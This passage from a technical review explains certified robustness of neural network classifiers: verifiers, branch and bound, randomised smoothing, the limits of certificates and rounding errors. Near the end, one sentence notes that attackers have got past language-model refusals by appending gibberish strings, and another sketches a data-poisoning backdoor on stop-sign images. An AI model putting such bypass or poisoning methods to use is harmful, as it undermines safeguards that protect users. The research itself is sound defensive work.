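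| Training | Natural accuracy | Certified accuracy | Attack accuracy | Gap (points) | Unstable ReLUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49% | 55.99% | 56.10% | 0.11 | 0.97–1.26% |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60% | 57.11% | 57.28% | 0.17 | 1.16–1.69% |
| TAPS | 74.44% | 61.27% | 62.62% | 1.35 | 1.00–1.68% |
| STAPS | 77.05% | 64.21% | 66.09% | 1.88 | 1.32–2.64% |
| SABR | 77.86% | 63.61% | 65.56% | 1.95 | 1.37–2.82% |
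| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 64.41% | 67.69% | 3.28 | 1.53–3.42% |

The attack is nearly exact for the IBP network, where 11 of 10,000 images remain undecided. For the MTL-IBP network, 328 remain undecided. In the benchmark's other settings, which include MNIST, CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 and the larger TinyImageNet dataset, the gap was at most 0.8 points for every certified training method.

The gap is only an upper limit on the overstatement, because the verifier may have run out of time on some robust images. The attack combined PGD with the verifier's own search for counterexamples, which divides the problem into cases, so PGD alone might have given slightly higher scores.

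### Why attacks work so well on IBP networks

The last column of the table helps explain the narrow gaps. ReLUs that switch within the region break the loss surface into pieces, which Mao and colleagues call loss fragmentation. A gradient attack may then climb towards the wrong peak. In the two-ReLU example network, the switch at x = 0.7 separates most of PGD's starting points from the errors.

If no unit switched on or off within the perturbation region, FGSM aimed at each wrong class in turn would find the exact worst case, as it does on a linear model. IBP training gets close to this condition because it tightens its bounds partly by keeping units off throughout the region.

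To measure fragmentation, Mao and colleagues ran each network on 50 randomly changed versions of an input and counted the ReLUs that switched. This count is a lower bound, since more samples might reveal more switches. The upper figures in the table come from IBP, which identifies every unit that could switch. In the IBP network, about 1 per cent of units are unstable. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, IBP training left about a third as much fragmentation as EDAC, an adversarial training method. Adversarial training also reduced fragmentation compared with ordinary training.

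Fragmentation and the gap are only imperfectly related. TAPS has about as few unstable units as CROWN-IBP, but its gap is eight times as wide. Having few unstable units makes a network easier to attack, but it also makes the network easier to prove robust, because modern complete verifiers work by splitting unstable units into their active and inactive cases.

### When the verifier causes the gap

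A weak verifier can produce a wide gap between attack accuracy and certified accuracy, so the gap does not by itself discredit the attack score. If Mao and colleagues had certified their MTL-IBP network with IBP alone, certified accuracy would have been 0.62 per cent and the gap 67 points. Their stronger verifier reduced the gap to 3.28 points for the same network.

A second verifier of similar design helped very little. On a CIFAR-10 network at the same ε, the two disagreed on only 15 of 10,000 images. When one verifier fails to prove that a robust image is robust, the other may fail for the same reason.

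*FocusBranch* (2026) provides a recent comparison for a different kind of change, in which an attacker may alter a few pixels by any amount. On 100 images and a network with 512 neurons, it reports the following results:

| Pixels changed | Images with no known counterexample | Proved by FocusBranch | Proved by a version of CoVerD, an earlier verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 4 | 72 | 70 | 67 |
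| 5 | 57 | 52 | 30 |
| 6 | 46 | 29 | 13 |

At three pixels, every image without a known counterexample was robust. At five, the earlier verifier left 27 images undecided, and FocusBranch proved at least 22 of them robust. Each of the 17 images still undecided at six pixels may be robust or vulnerable, but the five-pixel results are a reason not to assume that all 17 are vulnerable.

### When to expect a large overstatement

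Huang and colleagues and Tjeng and colleagues together provide exact answers for 17 networks. On 11 of them, the attack score was less than four points too high. The other six are three SST networks tested on typos, two AG News networks and the MNIST network with ε = 0.4. In all six, the attack searched a large set of changes with limited means, either a gradient estimate for swapping letters or PGD over a very wide box. None of the six was trained with IBP. On the networks that were, attack scores were at most 0.7 points too high.

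Attack scores are least reliable for comparing different kinds of training, because the amount of overstatement depends on the training method. On SST typos, the overstatement reversed the ranking of adversarial training and IBP. Using the same attack for training and testing increases this risk, since the network has learned to resist the changes that attack tends to make. But the resulting error is not always large, and on AG News attack scores overstated robustness less for adversarial training than for ordinary training.

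Much less is known about large adversarially trained image networks. The only adversarially trained image network here whose exact robustness is known has 400 ReLUs, and its developers penalized large weights, which tends to make verification easier. The PGD attack overstated its robustness by only 0.71 points, and AutoAttack should miss fewer errors. But researchers can measure exact robustness only when a verifier finishes, and networks simple enough to verify are often easy to attack too, so attack scores may overstate robustness more on networks that can't be verified. An overstatement of a few points is a reasonable guess for the networks at the top of RobustBench, but nobody has measured it.

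## What does a certificate prove, and where does it come from?

A certificate is a proof about one network, one input and one perturbation region. For a classifier with weights θ, an input x with label y and a region R(x), it states:

for every x′ in R(x) and every class i other than y, s_y(θ, x′) > s_i(θ, x′).

In other words, the smallest margin anywhere in the region is positive. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) defines local robustness with the same "for every". For a CIFAR-10 image, this condition covers all the pictures in the region, including those no attack would ever try. The certificate is specific to the network's weights and the original image. If someone fine-tunes the network, its weights change and the old certificate no longer applies. A second photograph of the same object needs its own certificate.

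### The proof comes after training

The certified statement does not depend on the training method. Training can only make the proof easier to find. During IBP training, a loss below ln 2 on a training image proves that the current network is robust there, but the next update changes the weights, and the proof doesn't cover test images. Many newer methods don't minimise an upper bound on the worst-case loss. SABR, for example, passes only a small part of the perturbation region through IBP, so a low training loss doesn't prove robustness in the rest of the region.

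Developers therefore run a verifier on the finished network. For each test image, Mao and colleagues tried IBP and CROWN-IBP, and ran the slower verifier MN-BaB only if both failed. The choice of verifier greatly affects the result, as these certified accuracies for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 show:

| Training | Verified with IBP | Verified with CROWN-IBP | Verified with MN-BaB |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.22% | 54.57% | 55.99% |
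| TAPS | 28.22% | 50.14% | 61.27% |
| SABR | 12.12% | 44.79% | 63.61% |
| STAPS | 0.72% | 30.92% | 64.21% |
| MTL-IBP | 0.62% | 23.31% | 64.41% |

Each row describes one network, so its actual robustness is the same in all three columns. The IBP-trained network ranks first with the weakest verifier and last with the strongest.

### Incomplete and complete verifiers

IBP and CROWN-IBP are incomplete verifiers. If their lower bound on the margin is not positive, they cannot decide the case. MN-BaB is complete, so with enough time it would decide every case.

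Soundness is a separate requirement. A program that always answered "unknown" would be sound but useless. SobolBox, an entrant in the 2026 verification contest, gives more definite answers but is not sound. It searches for errors by sampling and optimisation, and may report that the property holds if it finds only acceptable outputs. Such answers are attack results rather than certificates, and its developer describes them as "high-confidence but unsound", according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

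Results from the same contest suggest how far incomplete methods go. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entrant, runs PGD and then computes CROWN-type bounds without splitting the problem further. On the main track's 3,373 problems, it found 1,007 counterexamples and 544 proofs, while the winner, α,β-CROWN, found 1,182 counterexamples and 1,982 proofs. SuperSimple thus came much closer to the winner on counterexamples than on proofs. Better bounds and splitting do not explain the whole difference between the tools, because SuperSimple also ran without a graphics processor and took part in fewer sets of problems.

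### Branch and bound

Most leading verifiers turn an incomplete method into a complete one by dividing the problem into cases, a technique known as branch and bound:

1. Compute a lower bound on the margin over the region.
2. If the bound is positive, the region contains no error.
3. If it is not, look for an actual error in the region, and stop if the search finds one.
4. Otherwise, split the region in two and apply the same steps to each piece.

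The verifier has a proof once every piece has a positive bound. The example network with w = 2 needs only one split. Its margin is m(x) = 1 − 0.5·ReLU(−x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.7), and IBP gives these bounds:

| Range of x | ReLU(−x) | ReLU(x − 0.7) | Guaranteed margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.3 | −0.1 |
| −1 to 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 0.3 | 0.4 |

The split removes the false alarm, because only one of the two ReLUs can be active in each half. Both halves have a positive bound, so the network is robust on the whole region.

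With w = 4, the left half again has a bound of 0.5, but the bound on the right half is −0.2. If the verifier tests x = 1, it finds a margin of −0.2, so x = 1 is a counterexample. If it tested only the midpoint of each piece, it would still find an error after five splits, at x ≈ 0.97.

An image has too many inputs for this kind of splitting. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, and halving the range of each one once would produce 2³⁰⁷² pieces. Verifiers for larger networks usually split on the unstable ReLUs instead. In the example, splitting the input at zero is equivalent to splitting on the left-hand ReLU, because that ReLU switches at zero.

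Once every ReLU has a fixed state, linear programming, a standard method for optimising a linear function under linear constraints, finds the exact minimum margin. The procedure therefore always finishes in principle, but *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) explains that in the worst case it has to examine every combination of ReLU states.

An exact verifier can usually skip most ReLU combinations, because one positive bound on a piece settles every combination within it. The verifier by Tjeng and colleagues settled most images on their adversarially trained MNIST network, even though the unstable ReLUs allowed about 10¹⁶⁴ combinations per image.

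*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), an earlier complete verifier, delays splitting. It treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables whose values may temporarily violate the ReLU function. It repairs these violations one at a time and splits on a ReLU only when it has had to repair it repeatedly. Katz and colleagues applied it to 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each. They proved, for example, that a network always advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. This kind of proof can therefore cover a range of flight conditions as well as small changes to one input.

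### Why the exact problem is NP-complete

Every known algorithm for deciding whether a region contains an error takes exponential time on some networks, because the problem is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "yes". An NP-complete problem is one of the hardest in the class, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for all the others.

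For ReLU networks, the evidence can be a list of which ReLUs are on and which are off at the input that causes the error. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) shows that linear programming can then check quickly whether any input produces those states and the required output. The paper uses this list instead of the input itself because the input's numbers might be too long to check quickly.

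To show that the problem is as hard as any in NP, Katz and colleagues turned a logic problem called 3-SAT into a network. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause holds. A simplified version of their construction gives each variable an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true), with a clean value of 0.5. The margin is a sum of two kinds of terms:

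- For the clause "a or b or not c", add ReLU(c − a − b). Among the true-or-false choices, this is 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds.
- For each variable a, add ReLU(a) − 2·ReLU(a − 0.5). This is 0 when a is 0 or 1, and positive in between.

No term is negative, so the margin reaches zero only where every variable is 0 or 1 and every clause holds. If a tie counts as an error, the network is robust exactly when the formula has no solution. A verifier that was fast on all networks would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, which nobody knows how to do. The 2026 contest included 100 networks based on this idea, half of them built from formulas that have a solution.

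NP-completeness describes the worst case, and many real networks are much easier to verify. But a proof of robustness, unlike a counterexample, may have to account for an exponential number of pieces, and nobody knows a general way to shorten it.

### Proved, refuted or undecided

A complete verifier with a time limit can end with a proof, a counterexample or no answer. The contest awards 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, deducts 150 points for a wrong answer, and gives zero for a timeout.

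Certified accuracy counts only the proofs, so the number of undecided inputs matters as well. For one of the contest's problem sets, the organisers describe six networks trained with MTL-IBP. α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 images per network:

| Dataset and ε | Network | Natural accuracy | Proved | Undecided | True robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04–72.62% |
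| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28–74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.49–36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 34.60–35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 27.81–30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 28.35–32.36% |

The upper limit in the last column is the proved share plus the undecided share. In the first two rows, the wide network's certified accuracy is almost six points lower than the standard network's, but the wide network may be more robust, because the verifier left more than twice as many of its images undecided.

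Adversarially trained networks have the most extreme figures of this kind. Mao and colleagues list the certified accuracy of their PGD-trained networks as about 0 per cent in all five settings, including one on MNIST where accuracy under attack was 98.97 per cent. Each figure is based on ten images. The verifier certified none of them within its 1,000-second limit, so the zeros mean only that it found no proofs and are not evidence of errors.

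Finding no proofs for the first ten images also gives only a rough estimate of the verifier's success rate. If those images are typical, the true rate could still be as high as about 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Measuring it would have meant running the verifier on the other 9,990 images, which could have taken almost 116 days per network.

Two other results support interpreting the zero as a lack of proof. The MTL-IBP network also scores close to zero when IBP is the only verifier, yet MN-BaB proved it robust on most images. Tjeng and colleagues could exactly verify a much smaller PGD-trained MNIST network, and found it robust on about 90 per cent of images. Neither result proves that the large PGD-trained networks are robust, and without a proof, users have no guarantee for a particular input, however robust the network may be.

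### What certified accuracy says about new inputs

Each certificate is a proof about one input. A certified accuracy of 64 per cent on 10,000 test images means that the verifier proved 6,400 cases. For new images, this figure is only a statistical estimate of how often the verifier would succeed given the same time limit, and it doesn't certify any of them.

For a certified share p measured on n randomly drawn inputs, the 95 per cent sampling error is approximately

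1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n).

With p = 0.64, the margin of error is 0.9 percentage points for 10,000 inputs, 3 points for 1,000 and 9 points for 100. A result of 64 per cent on 100 images is therefore compatible with a true rate of about 55 to 73 per cent, even though all 64 proofs are valid.

The formula applies to one finished network, and training again with the same settings gives different weights and a different score. Mao and colleagues trained their MTL-IBP network with three random seeds and obtained an average certified accuracy of 64.00 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.37 points. They note that earlier papers reported only the best of three runs. Choosing a network by its test score makes that score a somewhat too optimistic estimate of how it will do on new data.

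A larger problem is that new inputs may not resemble the test set. Across six CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 2/255, each trained with a different method, Mao and colleagues found 4,311 images that the verifier certified on every network and 2,350 that it certified on none. If certification on each network were independent of the others, the expected counts would be 507 and 35. Some images are evidently much harder to certify than others for all six methods. If a deployed camera produces more of these hard images, the certified share will fall by an amount that the sampling error does not measure.

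### Certificates at run time

A test set comes with labels, so certified accuracy can exclude images that the network misclassifies. In use, the correct label y is unknown, but a verifier can substitute the class the network predicts for the input and try to prove that no other class wins anywhere in the region. This certificate shows that the prediction is constant across the region, though the prediction may be wrong.

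Researchers have deliberately certified wrong predictions. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) measures an adversarial example's strength by the size of the region around it where the classifier provably gives the wrong class.

The MTL-IBP network with 64.41 per cent certified accuracy misclassifies 21.18 per cent of unchanged test images. If all those wrong predictions were provably constant, about a quarter of its run-time certificates would be for wrong answers. The real share is probably lower, because wrong predictions often have small margins.

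A run-time certificate is useful because it can show that an attack within the certified limit did not change the network's prediction. Suppose an attacker changed each pixel of an image by at most ε before the network received it. The original image then lies within ε of the received one, inside the certified region, so the network would have predicted the same class for both. This argument requires that if the attacker can change one input into another, the reverse change is also allowed. It can fail for word substitutions if the list for "films" includes "movies" but the list for "movies" does not include "films".

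An operator could accept certified predictions and send the rest to a person. That requires a verifier fast enough for the application, and a time limit of 1,000 seconds per image would usually be far too long.

### Probabilistic certificates from randomised smoothing

The certificates so far are deterministic, meaning that their conclusions hold with certainty apart from numerical errors and software bugs. Randomised smoothing gives a different kind of guarantee. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) turns an ordinary classifier into a smoothed one, which returns the class the original is most likely to predict when normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ is added to the input. The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original network.

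If the most likely class has probability p, where p is above one half, the prediction is constant within a straight-line distance of

σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, p = 0.84 corresponds to about one standard deviation. The worst case is a flat decision boundary, because moving directly towards it lowers p as quickly as possible.

The example network with w = 4 comes very close to this case. It makes errors above x = 0.95 and, outside the usual region, below x = −2. With the input at 0 and σ = 0.5, the prediction under noise is correct with probability 0.971, which gives a certified radius of 0.95. The smoothed classifier starts making errors at almost exactly that distance. Smoothing has not removed the errors above x = 0.95, but the certificate correctly excludes them.

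For a real network, nobody can calculate p exactly, so the procedure estimates it by running the network on many noisy copies of the input and uses a cautious lower limit. If 971 of 1,000 copies give the same class and the permitted chance of error is one in 1,000, the lower limit is about 0.951 and the radius shrinks to 0.83. With 100,000 copies and the same proportion, the radius would be about 0.94. The chance of error applies to each input, so among 10,000 inputs, up to ten on average could receive a certificate based on a lower limit that is above the true p.

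In return, the method needs no bounds on the network's internal values and works for any classifier that stays accurate on noisy inputs. Cohen and colleagues certified 49 per cent of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5, when no other certified defence had been feasible on that dataset.

That figure can't be compared directly with certified accuracy on a box. According to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022), the usual form of Gaussian smoothing certifies only balls defined by straight-line distance, although other noise distributions can give other shapes. In an image with 150,528 pixel values, a common size for ImageNet, the largest box that fits inside a ball of radius 0.5 lets each value change by only about a third of a brightness level.

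Deterministic methods do better than smoothing on the boxes used in most of this literature. Mao and colleagues compared their CIFAR-10 results with those of a recent smoothing method, whose best certified accuracy was 51.98 per cent at ε = 2/255 and 14.57 per cent at ε = 8/255, compared with 64.41 and 35.41 per cent for MTL-IBP. Deterministic methods have difficulty with balls. A verifier that passes a ball of radius 1 through a network as intervals would have to enclose it in a box that covers every possible image.

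## What does a certificate leave unproved?

Even when its proof is correct, a certificate covers only a region of permitted versions of one input. An attacker can make a change outside this region, and the region can include changes that alter the correct answer. At run time, the input being certified may also be one that someone has already tampered with.

### Changes outside the region

The example network with w = 2 is robust for ε = 1, with a smallest margin of 0.4. Its margin reaches zero at x = 1.2, so a slightly larger change causes an error. The certificate for ε = 1 would be the same if the network were correct up to x = 100. Real networks can also fail just beyond the ε used in training. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) note in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that an MNIST network adversarially trained with ε = 0.3 has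 very little robustness at ε = 0.4.

What a certificate covers depends on the shape of the region as well as its size. A CIFAR-10 certificate for ε = 2/255 covers a picture in which all 3,072 values change by two brightness levels, but not one in which a single value changes by three, even though the second picture is about 37 times closer to the original in straight-line distance.

Many ordinary changes fall far outside such a box. If a handwritten digit rotates slightly, some pixels at the edge of a stroke go from black to white. Fog changes a whole photograph. A certificate for word substitutions doesn't cover a rephrased sentence. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) lists physical attacks that also fall outside the box, including eyeglasses and T-shirts that fool face recognition and patches that make a vehicle read a stop sign as a speed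 limit. A patch covers only part of the picture but can change the pixels there completely.

A verifier can sometimes handle these changes if someone defines a new region for them. Mangal and colleagues point out that for rotations, the region can be every angle up to a stated limit. Each new region requires a separate proof. Weather and rephrasing are harder to describe with a few bounded numbers.

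The usual box can also include changes that no real attacker could make. It allows a separate adjustment to every pixel, which requires complete control over the network's input. Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign doesn't have that control. Some of the certified training may therefore go toward resisting these unrealistic changes, while the sticker remains outside the box.

### Certified networks on corrupted digits

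Certified training might still help with changes that the certificates don't cover. Mao and colleagues tested this on MNIST-C, a set of MNIST digits with 15 kinds of corruption that leave the digits recognisable. They compared ordinary, adversarial and certified training, using ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.3 for the last two. None of the networks had trained on the corruptions. They scored each network by dividing its accuracy on the corrupted digits by its natural accuracy, so that lower natural accuracy alone would not reduce the score.

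The results depended heavily on the type of corruption. Certified training did especially well on digits reduced to their outlines, while adversarial training did better on digits with a stripe across them. Both did badly when the brightness changed. In similar tests on CIFAR-10, both kinds of training helped with blur, noise and pixelation, but they left models less resilient to changes in brightness and contrast than ordinary training did.

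Mao and colleagues attribute this to distance, because certified training improves robustness close to the original image and a global change in brightness moves the image too far away. Brightening a CIFAR-10 image by a tenth of the full range moves every value about 13 times as far as ε = 2/255 allows. But distance can be only part of the explanation, because certified training also helped when digits were reduced to their outlines, which changes many pixels from white to black.

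The networks' ranking by certified accuracy did not correlate strongly with their ranking on corrupted digits, and changing the training ε usually made little difference. In *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness*, Siedel, Vock and colleagues (2022) cite earlier findings that training against worst-case changes gives only limited or selective protection against random corruption, and vice versa. Anyone who expects blur or poor lighting therefore has to test for it directly.

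### When a permitted change alters the correct answer

Robust training assumes that every input in the region has the same correct label as the original. If that is false, a network's prediction can be provably constant across the region and still be wrong in part of it. Tramèr and colleagues looked for such cases on MNIST by changing digits until people read them differently.

Their automated method took a test digit and searched for the closest training digit of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts. It then changed the test digit's pixels towards those of the training digit, as far as ε permitted. The team made 100 images this way for each ε. One team member also edited 50 digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit.

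Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unmodified. An altered image counted as a success if at least 70 per cent of the people who labelled it chose the same new digit. All the evaluators agreed on 98 of 100 unmodified digits.

| Altered images | ε | Share that people read as a new digit |
|---|---|---|
| Automated | 0.3 | 21% |
| Edited by hand | 0.3 | 26% |
| Automated | 0.4 | 37% |
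| Edited by hand | 0.4 | 88% |

Tramèr and colleagues ran a provably robust network on the images with ε = 0.4. Its developers had proved that the network would still assign the original test label to at least 87 per cent of test digits after any change of that size. On the 100 automated images, it gave the original label 96 per cent of the time, which is consistent with the proof. However, it agreed with the human labels on only 63 per cent of those images and on 12 per cent of the hand-edited ones, close to the 10 per cent expected from random guessing among ten digits.

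The certificates all correctly stated that the network's answer would not change, but for many of the images that answer had become wrong. With ε = 0.4, a white stroke can fade to 0.6 while the black background brightens to 0.4, so a perturbation can weaken one digit and draw another. At ε = 0.5, the region around every MNIST image would contain the same uniformly grey picture, so a network could be robust on digits of at most one class.

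Robust training also made networks worse on these images than ordinary training did. Among the automated images with ε = 0.3 that people had relabelled, an ordinary network matched the new label on 33 per cent, while a network adversarially trained with that ε matched it on none. This comparison used only about 21 images, but in a larger experiment with a range of training ε values, networks trained to resist larger changes also matched people's labels less often.

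Standard test digits don't reveal this problem because they are clean and centred. In MNIST, for example, the number of pixels brighter than one half is a fairly good clue that a digit is an 8, and it remains so when pixel values change by up to 0.4. A network can rely on this clue and score well on the test set, even though an image can have many bright pixels without being an 8. When Tramèr and colleagues added small rotations and shifts to the training, the networks agreed with people more often, but those trained with a large ε still agreed less often than an ordinary network.

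### Class separation as a limit on ε

Suppose two images with different labels differ by at most 2ε in every pixel. The image halfway between them is within ε of both, and the network can give it only one label. No training can therefore make the network correct on every image within ε of either one. To avoid such conflicts, ε must be less than half the smallest distance between images of different classes.

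In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured this distance for several datasets. They defined the distance between two images as the largest difference in any pixel value, which matches the box-shaped region.

| Dataset | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Half of that distance | Common choices of ε |
|---|---|---|---|
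| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.369 | 0.1 and 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.106 (27/255) | 0.008 (2/255) and 0.031 (8/255) |

Common choices of ε are below the limit, but the provably robust network that Tramèr and colleagues tested used ε = 0.4, which is above it. At that size, the regions around at least two MNIST training digits with different labels overlap.

Half the distance is only an upper limit on ε. A smaller ε can still be too large, because the distance is measured between images already in the dataset and an attacker can create new ones. On MNIST, where the limit is 0.369, people gave a different label to about a fifth of the automatically generated images at ε = 0.3. For CIFAR-10, Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 25/255, just under the limit, reliably misled human labellers. Bartoldson's team judged that some attacked images were no longer recognisable as their class even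 at 8/255.

There are other reasons to treat these figures cautiously. Adding images to a dataset can reduce the smallest distance between classes but never increase it, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not show how close the classes come outside the datasets. The distance also depends only on the pixel that differs most between two images. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) notes that this difference is nearly always close to 1, so it reveals little about how alike the images are. Classes can also be separate without forming tight groups. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) describes datasets in which an image lies closer to some image of another class than to any other image of its own class.

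The limit also doesn't indicate which ε to train with. Siedel and colleagues trained classifiers on images with random noise of various sizes. On CIFAR-10, natural accuracy was highest with noise of about 0.01, a tenth of the limit. On a simple two-dimensional dataset, the best noise level was 0.007, well above the limit of 0.004.

A better measure of distance would help, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a perfect one is as hard as solving the classification task itself. A perfect measure would place every image closer to all images with the same label than to any image with a different one, so a program could label any new picture by copying the label of its nearest neighbour. In their example, replacing the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple changes the image by the same straight-line distance as adding random noise that leaves the bird clearly visible.

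Mangal and colleagues prove that a network's accuracy against any attacker who stays within the region is at least its certified accuracy, provided the correct label never changes within the region. This assumption fails on MNIST at ε = 0.4, which is how a network with 87 per cent certified accuracy could score 63 per cent against human labels. Developers therefore need people to check whether the correct label changes within a region, at least on a sample of its most extreme images.

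### Valid certificates for wrong predictions

A run-time certificate rules out an attack that moved the original input by at most ε, but an attacker who moves it further can obtain a certificate for the wrong answer.

The example network with w = 1 is correct at x = 0, and a verifier can prove that it is robust there for ε = 1. Suppose an attacker moves the input to x = 3, where the margin is −1.3. The margin is negative everywhere from x = 2 to x = 4, so the verifier can also prove that the wrong prediction stays the same within ε = 1 of the altered input. Both certificates are correct, but the second doesn't show that the input was moved.

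For images, the difficulty is making a large change that people don't notice. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, did this with smooth changes, mostly gradual lightening and darkening, that moved the image well inside a wrong class. They tested eight large CIFAR-10 networks trained with CROWN-IBP for ε = 8/255. On average, the networks gave a correct answer with a certificate for 28.8 per cent of natural images, and a wrong answer with a certificate for 32.7 per cent of altered images. The examples printed in the paper look natural, but no numerical limit guarantees that every altered image does.

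A large certified radius does not show that an image is unaltered either. With randomised smoothing on CIFAR-10 at a noise level of 0.5, the average radius was 0.65 for altered images and 0.47 for natural ones. On ImageNet at the same noise level, the order was reversed, with 0.38 for altered images and 0.61 for natural ones. A radius threshold that roughly filters out altered images on one dataset may therefore favour the attacker on another.

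*Et Tu Certifications* (2023) likewise concludes that a certificate cannot show whether an input is genuine or altered, and warns that users who don't know this may have a false sense of security. It also shows that attackers can use certificates to guide the search for adversarial examples. The median change to the input was over 10 per cent smaller with this attack than with comparable ones.

Loose definitions add to the confusion between robustness and correctness. In *Cascading Robustness Verification*, Maleki and colleagues (2026) define the label as the class the network scores highest, but also call it the true class. Under that definition, a robustness score also counts inputs that the network consistently misclassifies.

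### Training data, surrounding systems and unwritten goals

A certificate applies to the finished weights, however they were trained. Suppose an attacker poisons the training data by adding pictures of stop signs with a small yellow square, all labelled as speed limit signs. The trained network may read clean stop signs correctly, and a verifier may prove it robust on them. Adding the square moves an image far outside the region the proof covers, so the network can still read a stop sign with the square as a speed limit sign. If the attacker's signal were faint enough to fit inside the region, a certificate would rule out its effect on that image. But if the attacker mislabelled ordinary pictures instead, the network could learn to give the same wrong answer throughout the region.

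Most networks are also parts of larger systems, and the certificate covers only the network. The certified region is defined on the numbers that enter the network, usually after other software has cropped and resized a camera image. If the crop shifts by one pixel, the certificate may not cover the new input. A correct classification can still lead to an accident if the planning software brakes too late.

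Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have barely explored whether a robust network makes the whole system safe. They cite work on vision-based control in which more accurate networks allowed stronger safety proofs for the system. They also cite a finding that robustly trained networks tend to be more accurate on inputs where they are robust. Together, these findings suggest that robustness helps make the system safe, but the second is only a correlation.

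Some goals can't be certified, because a verifier needs a precise set of inputs and a condition it can check on the output. The aircraft networks that Katz and colleagues verified meet these requirements, since their inputs are quantities such as distance and their outputs are a short list of advisories. Developers want a language model to refuse harmful requests however a user words them, but nobody has a formula for every wording of a harmful request or for every harmful answer. Mangal and colleagues note that attackers have overcome such refusals by adding strings of apparent gibberish to a request.

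A second network could judge whether two inputs have the same meaning or whether an answer is harmful. But an attacker may be able to fool both networks at once, and a proof that relies on the judge is only as reliable as the judge's decisions.

### What a narrow proof can contribute

Mangal and colleagues accept that real attackers can make changes outside the usual box, but defend certification as a minimum requirement. If a change too small to see can alter a network's answer, the network is relying on something irrelevant to the task. A certificate rules this out for one input, even against future attacks of the same size, which no attack test can do. They also cite findings that robustness to small pixel changes can improve robustness to other changes, and some methods also work for other regions, such as ranges of rotation.

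Tramèr and colleagues are less optimistic. They suggest that robustness within simple distance limits may be futile as a route to robustness against arbitrary attacks, and they found some harm even from training with small ε. Their evidence is a strong argument against certifying ever larger boxes but a weaker one against certifying small boxes, because the harm appeared on images changed by much more than ε. A proof for a small box can therefore be worth having if something else handles the changes outside it.

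A bank that scans handwritten account numbers would be a favourable case for a certificate. The best MNIST network that Mao and colleagues trained for ε = 0.1 has a certified accuracy of 98.52 per cent. Suppose measurements show that the scanner's noise exceeds 0.1 in one digit in 1,000. If the bank's digits resemble the test set and noise of up to 0.1 never changes what a person would read, the network reads at least 98.42 per cent of digits correctly. This bound holds whatever the pattern of the noise.

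That limit still allows 1.58 errors per 100 digits, so up to 12.6 per cent of eight-digit account numbers could be misread. The bank would need a check digit or a human reader to catch these errors. It would also have to test the software that finds and crops each digit, know where the training data came from, and have another defence against people who alter digits with a pen.

A certificate does not show how much harm a mistake would do, which depends on what the rest of the system does with a wrong answer. Siedel and colleagues, who write about industrial machinery, note that European rules require a risk assessment to cover both the probability and the severity of a hazardous event. A certificate can help estimate the probability once someone has measured how inputs vary in use, but the severity has to be assessed separately.

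## Can a certificate be wrong?

A certificate can be false even within the region it covers. Most proofs assume that the network computes with exact real numbers, but a deployed network rounds almost every result. Bugs in the verifier can also produce false proofs.

### How rounding changes a margin

Networks usually run in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Single precision keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal digits. It can represent every whole number up to 16,777,216, but only every second whole number just above that, so adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again.

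Suppose a network's last layer computes the margin by adding four terms: 16,777,216, 1, −16,777,216 and −0.5. The exact margin is 0.5, so the prediction should be correct. The computed margin depends on the order of the additions and on the precision:

| Order of addition | Precision | Computed margin |
|---|---|---|
| 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 − 0.5 | Single | −0.5 |
| 1 − 0.5 + 16,777,216 − 16,777,216 | Single | 0 |
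| 16,777,216 − 16,777,216 + 1 − 0.5 | Single | 0.5 |
| Any of these | Double | 0.5 |

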